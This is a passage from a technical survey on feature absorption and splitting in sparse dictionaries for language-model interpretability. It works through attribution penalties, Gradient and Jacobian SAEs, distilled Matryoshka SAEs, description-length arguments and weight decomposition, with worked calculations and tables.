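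Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They list both splitting and absorption among the method's limitations, and illustrate absorption with the example of a latent for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Their concrete test was for splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Each latent fired on only some of the prompts, and latents in larger transcoders seemed to be less general. The test can't distinguish a set of context-specific latents from a general latent with gaps, but in either case no single latent fully covers the concept.

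The consequences are visible in attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues use to show how active latents influence each other and the model's output on one prompt. In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents are active on "Digital", each representing the word in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, and all three latents have positive connections to the same later latents. The researchers therefore grouped them by hand into a "supernode", a set of latents that the graph treats as one.

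This resembles what Chanin and colleagues saw with "short", where word latents also convey the first letter. But the example isn't evidence of absorption by itself, because it doesn't show that the transcoder has a general "starts with D" latent that failed to fire on "Digital".

Supernodes can partly compensate when a transcoder merges parent and child. The connection from one latent to a later one is the first latent's activation times a linear function of what it writes. If the later latent reads along a direction r, the separate parent and child contribute u₁ · r and u₂ · r, and the merged latent contributes their sum, (u₁ + u₂) · r. A supernode that contains the parent and all its children therefore has the right overall effect on each prompt, whichever decomposition the transcoder learned. But the supernode can't show how much of a merged latent's effect comes from the parent, and suppressing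 the supernode also removes the child's own contribution.

The grouping is also hard to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents by their decoder directions and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They describe the manual work as slow and likely to lose information. Different members of a group may be active on different prompts, so it is hard to check whether a mechanism found on one prompt generalises. They expect a real solution will need dictionaries with several levels of abstraction, and they suggest Matryoshka designs as a possible start.

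Later work on cross-layer transcoders has focused on other measures. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source library for training them and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. It reports explained variance of 0.7–0.8 and a replacement score of about 0.8, which measures how much of the influence in an attribution graph passes through latents instead of unexplained error. Neither metric measures whether a general latent has gaps, because a merged latent reconstructs the output just as well and carries the same total influence. The paper favors cross-layer transcoders because per-layer transcoders often learn the same feature again at several layers. Sharing a latent across layers removes those duplicates but doesn't combine the different latents for "Digital" within a layer.

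In public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents writing mostly to later layers tend to be the least similar to any neuron in the layer they read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original model's computation, which is a reason for caution about the shared latents. Training on a more global target may not easily fix this, because Draye and colleagues got unstable, noisy results when they optimised the replacement score directly.

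## Would penalising attribution favour a separate parent?

An attribution penalty depends on the estimated effect of each latent separately, so it can distinguish the parent-plus-child decomposition from the merged one even when their reconstructions are identical. The error terms of end-to-end and transcoder losses cannot do this, because they depend only on the dictionary's total output.

### The four-term loss

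In Anthropic's proposal, Chris Olah, Adly Templeton and two colleagues object that ordinary dictionary learning ignores gradients and weights. They want few features to be present on a given input, and few to affect what the model does with that input.

Write g for the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation vector *a*. Latent i adds zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction, so its attribution is zᵢ(dᵢ · g). The proposed loss is

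loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ + α · Σᵢ |zᵢ(dᵢ · g)| + β · |(a − â) · g|

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and L1 penalty of an ordinary SAE. The third, the attribution sparsity penalty, sums the absolute attributions, so it is large when many latents have sizeable estimated effects. The fourth, the unexplained attribution penalty, estimates how much the unreconstructed part of the activation affects the model's loss. Without it, the SAE could lower the third term by leaving influential directions out of its reconstruction.

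Penalising attribution takes less compute than end-to-end training. The gradient g comes from the unmodified language model, so it can be saved along with the activations. Multiplying g by the decoder matrix then gives the gradient for every latent.

Chanin and colleagues listed the proposal as a possible fix for absorption but didn't say why it should work. They were more hopeful about Meta-SAEs, which break down one SAE's latents by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions.

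### The cost of merging

Neither team applies the loss to a parent–child pair, so the following calculation is new. It uses the δ family from Chanin and colleagues' proof. On a child input, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and writes f₁, and the child latent fires at 1 and writes f₂ + δf₁. Let g₁ and g₂ be the components of the gradient along f₁ and f₂. The two absolute attributions then add up to

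(1 − δ)|g₁| + |g₂ + δg₁|

| g₁ (parent) | g₂ (child) | Separate (δ = 0) | Half merged (δ = 0.5) | Merged (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the gradients have the same sign, or one of them is zero, the sum is the same for every δ. When they have opposite signs, merging lowers the sum because the two effects partly cancel within a single latent. Keeping the parent separate therefore never gives a lower sum than merging. On inputs where only the parent is present, δ does not affect the sum.

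Reconstruction is exact throughout the family, so the first and fourth terms are zero. The L1 penalty on activations still favours merging, as in an ordinary SAE. Raising α can't reverse this, since the attribution penalty is at best neutral.

The result holds for any number of latents. If the reconstruction is exact and the decoder has no bias, the signed attributions on an input always add up to a · g, however the dictionary divides the activation. The sum of their absolute values is at least |a · g|, and is larger only if some attributions are positive and others negative. A single latent that reconstructs the whole activation always reaches the minimum. The attribution sparsity penalty therefore penalises opposing effects between latents, and merging the latents is one way to avoid them.

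### How often the gradients oppose each other

Opposing gradients are probably common. The gradient depends on which word came next in the text, so the same feature can lower the loss on one occurrence of "short" and raise it on another.

Suppose three words, A, B and C, are equally likely to come next. The parent feature raises the model's score for A and the child feature raises its score for B, by one unit each. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's score is the word's predicted probability, minus 1 if the word does come next:

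| Next word | g₁ (parent) | g₂ (child) | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Merging halves the average attribution penalty, even though the two features have quite different downstream effects. If both features promoted word A instead, their gradients would always agree and merging would not change the penalty. So the incentive to merge is stronger when the parent and child have distinct effects, which is when an interpreter would most want to keep them separate.

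The spelling task is closer to the neutral case. There the "short" latent affects the model's answer almost entirely through its S direction, so g₂ is about zero and g₁ is not (second row of the first table). An attribution penalty computed on spelling prompts would therefore do little to encourage or discourage absorption. On ordinary text, the rest of the meaning of "short" presumably matters a good deal.

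### Counting attributions instead of adding them up

Penalising the number of nonzero attributions, which an L1 penalty approximates, never favours the separate parent either. On a child input, if g₁ and g₂ are both nonzero, the separate decomposition has two nonzero attributions and the merged one has at most one. If only one gradient is nonzero, both decompositions have one.

Penalising attribution does have an effect when δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the child has no effect on the output, so that g₂ = 0. Only the parent latent has a nonzero attribution at δ = 0, and only the child latent does at δ = 1, but both do at any value in between. A count of latents with nonzero attribution would therefore be 1 at either end and 2 in between. With tanh as a smooth substitute for the count and g₁ = 2, the penalty is 0.96 at both ends and 1.52 at δ = 0.5.

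A dictionary that began with a clean parent might therefore keep it, because the first small step towards merging would raise the loss if α were large enough relative to λ. But the same barrier would prevent a merged pair from separating. The merged solution would still have the lower loss overall because of the L1 penalty on activations, and the clean parent would lose its protection if the child mattered much to the output.

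All these penalties treat each input separately, so they can't reward a parent latent for being useful on thousands of different words. A count of connections across the whole dictionary might do that.

The penalty could also replace the gradient with the measured effect of switching each latent off. Suppose later layers can get what they need from either the parent or the child. Switching off one of two separate latents then changes nothing, while switching off a merged latent removes both features and raises the loss, so the penalty would favour separate latents. If the later layers need both features, however, removing either one does the full damage. Separate latents then have two large effects and a merged latent has only one, so the penalty would favour merging. This objective would therefore protect parents whose information is redundant, which are not necessarily the important ones.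 It would also require an extra run of the later layers for every active latent.

### Exceptions to the implication

The fourth term can help when the child sometimes occurs without its parent. On such an input, a child latent that writes δf₁ leaves an unexplained attribution of δ|g₁|. This grows in proportion to δ, whereas the squared reconstruction error grows in proportion to δ², so the fourth term can outweigh the saving in the L1 penalty even when δ is small.

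With p₁₁ and p₀₁ again the probabilities of the pair and of the child alone, and leaving out changes in decoder length and the attribution sparsity penalty, the loss is lowest at

δ = (λp₁₁ − βp₀₁|g₁|) / (2p₀₁)

or at 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Here |g₁| is the average size of the gradient along the parent's direction on inputs with the child alone. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with exceptions, p₁₁ was 19 times p₀₁, so the parent would stay fully separate if β|g₁| exceeded 19λ. An end-to-end loss also gives more protection to parents that matter more, but under the earlier approximation it never brings δ all the way to zero.

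The attribution sparsity penalty strengthens this protection if the gradients agree on the exceptional inputs and weakens it if they conflict.

The effect would probably be weaker in a real SAE than the formula suggests, because the fourth term takes the absolute value of the whole error's estimated effect, and real SAEs make many errors at once. If the other errors have a much larger combined effect, an unwanted bit of the parent's direction will reduce the total about as often as it increases it. For first letters, the term does nothing to separate the pair, because "short" has no exceptions.

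### The trial in a one-layer model

Anthropic's team briefly tried the full loss on a one-layer transformer. The features seemed "about equally good" at first glance, but the team didn't consider this conclusive and planned to return to the idea later. They didn't report testing for absorption. A one-layer model is also a weak test of a downstream-aware objective, because it has little downstream computation to influence the dictionary.

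### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, put the gradient somewhere else. Their Gradient SAE is a TopK SAE trained only on reconstruction error, but it keeps the k latents with the highest values of

zᵢ · (1 + c · |dᵢ · g|)

instead of the k largest activations. They set c to 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the average size of dᵢ · g in their dictionaries was only about 0.00002 to 0.00003. The activation and the estimated effect therefore both had a substantial influence on the choice.

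If all features have the same strength, merging still does at least as well as keeping the parent separate. Each latent the SAE keeps removes one feature's worth of error, except the merged latent, which removes two. If the SAE drops the merged latent, the total error is the same as with separate latents.

A strong parent can reverse the result. In one example, k = 1 and the input has a parent of strength 2, a child of strength 1 and an unrelated feature of strength 1. Their attributions, already multiplied by c, are 2, −1.5 and 2. With separate latents, the selection values are 4, 2.5 and 3, so the SAE keeps the parent and has a squared error of 2. The merged latent fires at √5 ≈ 2.24, but its attribution is only 0.5 because the parent's and child's effects nearly cancel. Its selection value is therefore 2.74, so the SAE keeps the unrelated latent instead and has a squared error of 5. An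 ordinary TopK SAE would keep the merged latent and have an error of 1.

Gradient-weighted selection can therefore favour a separate parent, but only on inputs where the parent is strong, the child's effect opposes it, and other latents are competing for the same slots. Since the gradients change with the next word, it is hard to say how often this would matter over a whole training run.

Olmo and colleagues didn't report an absorption score. To look for splitting, they used the same proxy as Braun and colleagues, the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 32, Gradient SAEs had a higher average similarity than TopK or end-to-end SAEs, so by this measure they split features more.

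Some of this difference may come from dead latents. Olmo and colleagues think the spikes at the low end of their similarity distributions are latents that never fire. Of the TopK latents, 43% were dead, compared with 34% for the Gradient SAE. But dead latents can't explain why the Gradient SAE's average was also higher than the end-to-end SAE's, because the end-to-end SAE had the fewest, at 29%.

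The latents with the closest neighbours also tended to point in directions to which the model's loss was more sensitive. In the Gradient SAE, the average gradient along a decoder direction rose from 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ for latents with distant neighbours to 2.86 × 10⁻⁵ for latents with close ones. In the TopK SAE it rose less, from 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.37 × 10⁻⁵. Each average comes from only 30 latents. Plausibly, the Gradient SAE uses more of its latents to cover influential directions in finer detail. Olmo and colleagues say it is unclear whether this makes harmful splitting worse.

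The latents' firing rates point in the same direction. The median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens in the Gradient SAE, 0.43% in the TopK SAE and 1.10% in the end-to-end SAE. The Gradient SAE had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, but fewer that fired on just above 1%. A latent for a typical first letter would fire on a few per cent of tokens, so a shortage in that range is not encouraging. Still, firing rates can't show whether a particular parent latent fails to fire on some tokens where it should.

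The method helps most with steering, where researchers add a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Gradient SAE latents raised the probability of their associated words over five times as much as TopK latents did, with less effect on other words. This doesn't imply that parents and children are separate, because a merged latent can also have a strong and fairly specific effect.

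### Penalising the Jacobian

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cite absorption as a sign that SAE latents don't match the model's own computation. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and the other on its output. The loss includes both reconstruction errors and the sum of |Jᵢⱼ|, where Jᵢⱼ is how much output latent i changes per unit change in input latent j. This pushes each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

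Apply this to an MLP that turns the parent direction f₁ into u₁ and the child direction f₂ into u₂, with all four directions of length one and each pair orthogonal. On a child input, the sums are as follows:

| Input SAE | Output SAE | Sum of absolute Jacobian entries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 2.00 |
| Merged | Separate | 1.41 |
| Separate | Merged | 1.41 |
| Merged | Merged | 1.00 |

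If the paired latents are separate in both SAEs, each input latent drives one output latent, which is an ideal circuit diagram. Merging the pair in each SAE leaves only one connection and halves the penalty.

Merging the input latents reduces the sum of absolute effects whatever the output latents are. The merged latent's direction is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so its effect on any output latent is the sum of the parent's and child's effects divided by √2. By the triangle inequality, the absolute effects of the merged latent add up to at most 71% of those of the separate pair. This is true even if the MLP ignores the child. In that case, part of the reduction is an artefact of scale, because the merged latent fires at √2 and so a smaller effect per unit of activation produces the same output.

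The example assumes that the MLP responds linearly, which is nearly true in the basis of these SAEs. In a sample of 10,000 links between individual input and output latents, Farnik and colleagues classed 88% as linear and another 10% as linear above a threshold. When they subtracted 1 from an input latent, the Jacobian predicted the change in the output latent almost exactly in 97.7% of cases. The median activation was 2.5, so subtracting 1 was a large change but usually not enough to switch the latent off.

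In the main results, on Pythia models, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs, with only slightly worse reconstruction and similar automatic interpretability scores. The experiments didn't test whether Jacobian SAEs reduce absorption.

An informal experiment with the same aim did find splitting. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes dictionaries for Pythia-70M that learn which latents may connect to which. Some later latents were connected to separate latents for concepts such as "elephant", "lizard" and "cat", where one "animal" latent would have been enough. Many latents died during training, which makes the result hard to interpret. In a comment on the post, another researcher describes abandoning a similar project, which would have used gradients to penalise links in the attribution graph, because it needed too much compute.

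### Distilled Matryoshka SAEs

The only absorption scores for a dictionary built with attributions come from Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They worked on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. Their starting point was a public Matryoshka SAE, and they repeated the following cycle:

1. Compute the absolute attribution of every latent in the smallest nested dictionary over a sample of tokens, using decoder directions of length one.
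2. Give each latent a score equal to the 99th percentile of its attributions.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
4. Train a new Matryoshka SAE in which the core latents keep their encoder directions, frozen, and everything else starts from scratch, including the whole decoder.

After seven rounds of training, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores. Martin-Linares and Ling froze the encoder directions of these latents in new SAEs, which they trained at six sparsity levels and tested on SAEBench.

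In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the sparsity limit. Martin-Linares and Ling report that these SAEs matched or improved on ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, with the clearest gains on absorption and RAVEL. Automatic interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. Martin-Linares and Ling show absorption only in plots, without exact numbers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

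Attribution probably doesn't explain most of that gain, because it never enters the training loss. Each SAE is trained on reconstruction error at every nested size, plus a standard auxiliary term. The attributions are used only to choose which encoder directions to carry over, and three other parts of the method could reduce absorption by themselves.

The exemption from the sparsity limit removes the reason to merge. If the parent latent is in the core, it can fire on "short" without taking a slot from another latent, so merging it into a child latent frees no slot.

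Freezing the encoders makes it harder for a parent latent to develop gaps. An encoder frozen at f₁ can't become f₁ − f₂, the encoder of a fully absorbed parent, and in the main version the latent will keep firing on child inputs. But freezing would preserve any gap the encoder already had.

The 99th percentile favours latents that fire often. A latent active on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, however large its effect when it fires. The core can therefore include a latent for a common first letter but not one for "short". A rule based on firing frequency alone might have chosen many of the same latents.

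In an appendix, Martin-Linares and Ling report a version in which the core latents do count towards the limit, so that the frozen encoder directions are the only difference from an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. This is a fairer comparison, and they say the results follow the same overall trends. If those trends include absorption, the exemption isn't the whole explanation. But this version still has the frozen encoders and the frequency filter, and the text again includes no absorption figures.

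Their other control replaced the core with 197 random encoder directions. During training, the SAE almost stopped using the random core but kept using the distilled one, so the distilled directions are useful for reconstruction. This control doesn't test absorption, and random directions are a weak baseline. Isolating the effect of attribution would require a core of the same size, chosen from the same trained SAEs by firing frequency or by contribution to the reconstruction, with the encoders frozen in the same way.

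## Does the network itself use the parent as a separate unit?

None of the objectives so far consistently rewards keeping the parent latent separate. This matters little if separating parent from child only makes the dictionary tidier, but it matters more if the network itself uses "starts with S" as a single unit, with the same later neurons or attention heads reading the S direction whatever the word. In that case, a dictionary that merges the parent into its children would describe one mechanism as thousands of separate ones.

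### What the "short" experiment shows

The most direct evidence is still the "short" case from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. There, the main S latent (number 6510) does not activate, and the "short" latent (number 1085) supplies the S direction. Chanin and colleagues found that switching off latent 1085 affects the model's spelling only if the latent still contains the probe direction.

So later layers use the S direction on "short", but this doesn't show that they use it the same way for "snake" and "sugar". The model could have a separate mechanism for each word that combines the S direction with the word's identity. The ablation result makes this somewhat less likely, because the rest of latent 1085, which presumably identifies the word, had little effect on the answer. But other latents active on "short" could still identify the word.

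The "short" experiment measured only the final answer, on prompts that asked for the first letter. A more direct test would remove the S direction from many S-words and record which later neurons and heads respond. If the same ones respond in the same way each time, the network has a shared mechanism for the parent.

### Searching for absorption without labels

First-letter tests can't detect absorption in features that nobody has thought to label. The informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B mentioned earlier needed no labels, because it looked for latents that never fire together but affect some of the same latents in a later SAE.

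Suppose the later SAE has one latent that responds to the S direction and another that responds to "short". Switching off the merged latent affects both, while switching off the leftover parent latent affects only the S latent. Their shared effect on the S latent would identify the merged and leftover latents as a pair. It would also suggest that something downstream responds to the parent in both cases, which the "short" experiment does not settle.

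The scores didn't separate absorbed pairs from others. The false positives included pairs of single-token latents, such as "Barack" and "Obama", and pairs that seemed unrelated but may have had similar effects by chance. Other pairs fired together on newly written prompts, although they hadn't overlapped on about a million earlier ones.

The method can also miss real cases. If the later SAE has absorbed the same feature, it too has a merged latent and a leftover parent latent. Switching off the earlier merged latent then affects only the later merged one, and switching off the earlier leftover latent affects only the later leftover one, so the method finds no overlap. It therefore works best when the later SAE has avoided absorption.

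Comparing effects input by input doesn't work either. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the causal similarity of two latents can't exceed a weighted measure of how much they fire together, so it is zero for latents that never do. A search for absorption therefore has to average each latent's effects over its own inputs before comparing them, which makes coincidental similarities harder to rule out.

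### Counting connections

If the network does use the parent as a unit, the separate decomposition has an advantage that none of the losses so far can register. The following calculation is new. Suppose a parent has 20 children, only one of which can be present at a time. Three later units read the parent's direction, and each child has one further unit that reads only that child's direction. Count a connection whenever a latent writes something that a later unit reads:

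| | Parent-plus-child | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Connections from the parent latent | 3 | 3 |
| Connections from each child latent | 1 | 4 |
| Total for the dictionary | 23 | 83 |
| In use on a child input | 4 | 4 |
| In use on a parent-only input | 3 | 3 |

Each merged child latent needs its own copy of the parent's three connections, which adds 60 connections in total. But both decompositions use the same number of connections on any single input, so counting connections per input can't distinguish them. An attribution penalty also can't, because it adds up effects one input at a time. Only a penalty on the dictionary's connections as a whole would differ between the two decompositions.

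Such a penalty also requires fixed later units. If the later units are also learned, training can create a merged later latent for each child that produces all four responses. The merged dictionary then needs 20 connections for the children and 3 for the parent alone, the same total of 23, but uses only one connection on a child input instead of four. A penalty on connections between two learned dictionaries could therefore encourage merging in both. Using the model's own neurons or weights as the later units would prevent this.

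The advantage also depends on the parent and child affecting different units. If the same three units read the parent's direction and every child's, both decompositions need 63 connections, and the merged one uses fewer of them on each child input.

### Does a shorter description keep the parent?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state, including any dictionary it relies on. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply it to SAEs by counting the bits it would take to send the latent activations to someone who has the decoder, for a given reconstruction error.

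This criterion rejects the extreme solution in which every input has its own latent. A typical GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes about 1,405 bits per token. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token sequence has an L0 of 1, but identifying the right latent takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds.)

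Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a parent and child, "animal" and "bird". An ordinary SAE with absorption has a "bird" latent and a "generic animal" latent that never fire together. Their hierarchical code instead sends "animal" first, and sends "bird" only if "animal" is active. They show that this code is always shorter than the absorbed one, even though its L0 is higher.

However, the saving comes from the order in which the code sends the latents, not from the separate parent. Let H(p) be the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability p has happened. With the rates from the four-feature experiment, where the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the costs are:

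| Dictionary | How the activations are sent | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-plus-child | Each latent independently: H(0.25) + H(0.05) | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| Merged | Each latent independently: H(0.20) + H(0.05) | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Parent-plus-child | Child only if the parent is active | 0.30 | 0.992 |
| Merged | Leftover parent only if the child is inactive | 0.25 | 0.992 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, shows that the merged dictionary can use the same trick. Both dictionaries describe the same three possibilities (neither feature, the parent alone, or both), so an ideal code needs the same number of bits for either dictionary. If the code instead sends each latent independently, the merged dictionary needs fewer bits whenever the parent is present in fewer than half of inputs.

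When a parent has many children, merging can take fewer bits than even the hierarchical code. Suppose the parent occurs alone in 5% of inputs and with each of 20 children in 1%. Sending the merged latents independently takes 1.90 bits per input. Sending the parent first and then a separate yes or no for each child takes 2.02 bits, because it encodes the children independently even though only one can be present. Sending a single choice among the children instead reduces this to 1.86 bits, but that is again the ideal length for either dictionary.

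The number of bits needed to describe the dictionary and its connections could break the tie. Both dictionaries have 21 latents, so their decoders are the same size. A description that covered the later units would include the 60 extra connections, but only once, whereas it would include activations for every input. For the same reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the decoder's description length as negligible for large datasets.

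By a rough calculation, merging would give the shorter total description after about 45 child inputs, despite this one-time saving. If each connection takes 16 bits, 60 of them take 960 bits. Merging removes one active latent on every child input, which saves about 21.6 bits each time under Ayonrinde and colleagues' simple approximation for the GPT-2 SAE. So an MDL objective would favour the separate parent only if the objective's code for activations removed this per-input advantage, or if it gave connections much more weight than sending them once requires. Extra weight may be justified, because a person who wants to understand the network has to study its connections but doesn't have to read billions of activation vectors.

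Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The SAE that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents close to whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. This supports MDL as a guard against extreme splitting. But the experiment didn't test parent and child features, and the researchers used description length to choose between trained SAEs, not as a training loss.

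*HiPACE* (2026) addresses a related trade-off within families of concepts. It looks for the sparsity level at which one shared parent code becomes more efficient than spreading the parent across the children's codes. This might help predict when a dictionary keeps a parent, but a boundary based on sparsity doesn't account for how many later units take the parent as input.

### Decomposing the weights

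Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights, so it can't introduce new later units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such method motivated by description length. The method splits the weights into components that add up to the original network, uses as few components as possible on each input, and keeps each component simple. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, which tested superposition, compressed computation and representations spread across layers, but none tested parent and child features.

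*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) scaled up the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, expresses each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A second network estimates which subcomponents are necessary on a given input. Training then removes the others, fully or partly and in many combinations, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these combinations come from an adversarial search for the ones that change the output most.

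Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this rules out feature splitting. Suppose the decomposition replaces one general mechanism with many specialised copies and marks only one copy as necessary on each input. The output is correct when all the other copies are off, but training also leaves some of them on, and the combined output is then far too large.

Their experiments support this. They trained VPD with half, one, two and four times its usual number of subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. They also compared smaller and larger versions of each dictionary by the directions they write. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents per layer, 57.0% had more than one match in a version with about 32,000. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than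 one match in the largest.

Neither result measures absorption, and the argument against splitting doesn't cover it. A new calculation shows why. Suppose a weight matrix turns the parent direction f₁ into u₁ and the child direction f₂ into u₂, with f₁ and f₂ orthogonal and of length one. Two decompositions add up to exactly this matrix:

| | Parent subcomponent | Child subcomponent | Needed on a child input |
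|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Reads f₁, writes u₁ | Reads f₂, writes u₂ | Both |
| Merged | Reads f₁ − f₂, writes u₁ | Reads f₂, writes u₁ + u₂ | Child only |

On a child input, f₁ + f₂, the merged parent subcomponent has an activation of 1 − 1 = 0, so the adversary can leave it on or remove it without changing the output. On a parent-only input, the child subcomponent also has zero activation. The merged decomposition therefore passes every ablation test. It needs one subcomponent on a child input instead of two, so VPD's sparsity terms would favour it. The same construction works for 20 orthogonal children.

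VPD is better protected against absorption than an SAE when features vary in strength. If the parent's strength is 0.9 and the child's is 1, the merged parent subcomponent has a value of −0.1 and must subtract a little of u₁. The model then needs both subcomponents for an exact output, so merging doesn't reduce the number needed. An SAE latent can't be negative, so partial absorption still reduces the SAE's sparsity penalty. In VPD, merging helps only when the two strengths stay close to a fixed ratio or the training tolerates small errors.

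A few of the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues describe do look like an intact parent with a child. In one attention matrix, one subcomponent activates on punctuation, spaces, brackets and newlines, while another activates only on newlines and end-of-text tokens. The general one apparently still activates on newlines even though the other covers them. This is only one example, and the researchers didn't measure how reliably general subcomponents activate on specific inputs.

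The ablation guarantee is also approximate. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 with 20 steps of adversarial search but 25.3 with 160 steps, so a longer search could still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose ablation changed the output drastically.

VPD doesn't count total connections either. When Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components, they use a description-length criterion that leaves out the length of the dictionary's one-time description. They also note that a short description of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

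Decomposing weights doesn't by itself prevent a parent from merging with its child. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a form of parameter decomposition, in which each component reads its encoder direction and writes its decoder direction. Anything that keeps the parent separate therefore has to come from the additional constraints.

### Can varying strengths reveal the parent?

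In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) also rely on features that vary in strength. They assume that representations are sums of a fixed set of basic features. Under this assumption, they prove that large enough sparse dictionaries recover the firing patterns of both common parents and their children if the sparsity limit is suitable and the strengths vary enough.

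Their theory doesn't single out one correct child direction, however. If the parent has strength z₁ and direction f₁, and the child has strength z₂ and direction f₂, then for any number c,

z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ = (z₁ + cz₂)f₁ + z₂(f₂ − cf₁)

When c is positive, the parent and child latents still fire on the right inputs, but the child's direction changes. When c is negative, the parent latent fires less on child inputs, as in absorption. Peng and colleagues rule out negative values by allowing the child to be stronger than the parent, in which case a negative c could push the parent's activation below zero. Where strengths vary this much, an intact parent's firing pattern is better defined than its child's direction.

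Tests of the theory used text embeddings from two models and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. For words starting with "a", the best parent latent became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. This drop disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that the sparsity limit caused it. Across hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, average accuracy at every level was highest in the two largest dictionaries.

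This is good evidence that an ordinary reconstruction loss can sometimes recover a separate parent. It doesn't show that a network uses the parent as a unit, because a text embedding is the model's final output, so no later layers use it.

### When merging is acceptable

For a known feature, absorption can be defended as harmless compression. A merged dictionary still contains all of the parent's direction, so anyone can add up how much every active latent writes along it, and gaps in a single latent's firing do no harm. But this requires knowing the direction in advance, and one purpose of a sparse dictionary is to find features that nobody has labelled.

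Absorption could also be a labelling problem. If the label for latent 1085 were "short, including the fact that it starts with S", and the label for latent 6510 listed its exceptions, neither label would mislead a reader. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might help to recover hierarchies, because it leaves a recognisable difference between a latent's encoder and decoder. In the two-feature example, the child latent reads f₂ but writes f₁ + f₂, so subtracting f₂ from f₁ + f₂ gives the parent's direction, f₁. They caution that such differences can have other causes.

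Better labels would help someone reading the dictionary, but they wouldn't make the latents independent. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people should be able to understand each latent without tracking all the others. Their formal condition is about how a decoder combines latents, and any linear decoder meets it, even with absorption. But to understand when a leftover parent latent fires, a reader has to know which children have their own latents. Better labels also wouldn't separate the two roles of latent 1085, because switching it off to remove the first letter would still remove the rest of the meaning of "short".

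In other cases, merging is the more accurate description. If a child cancels the parent's effect, as "mice" does in the plural example, a parent latent that does not fire matches what the layer does. More generally, a child may change how later units respond to the parent, so that the parent has no fixed effect across all its children. This can happen for some children and not others. An objective that made the parent latent fire on every child input would then hide these exceptions in the network's computation.

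## Do changes to the sparsity structure work better, and can they be combined with downstream objectives?

Merging still lowers the downstream-aware losses, because a merged dictionary produces the same output with fewer or weaker activations. A more direct remedy is to change the loss so that it rises when a parent latent fails to activate. Matryoshka SAEs do this by training a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. They reduce absorption far more than any downstream-aware objective has so far.

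### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several dictionary sizes, each larger than the last. The first dictionary might contain latents 1 to 2,048, the second latents 1 to 6,144, and so on up to the full set. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

loss = Σₘ (‖a − âₘ‖² + λ · Sₘ)

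where âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is the sum of their activations. Latents near the front take part in every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general features.

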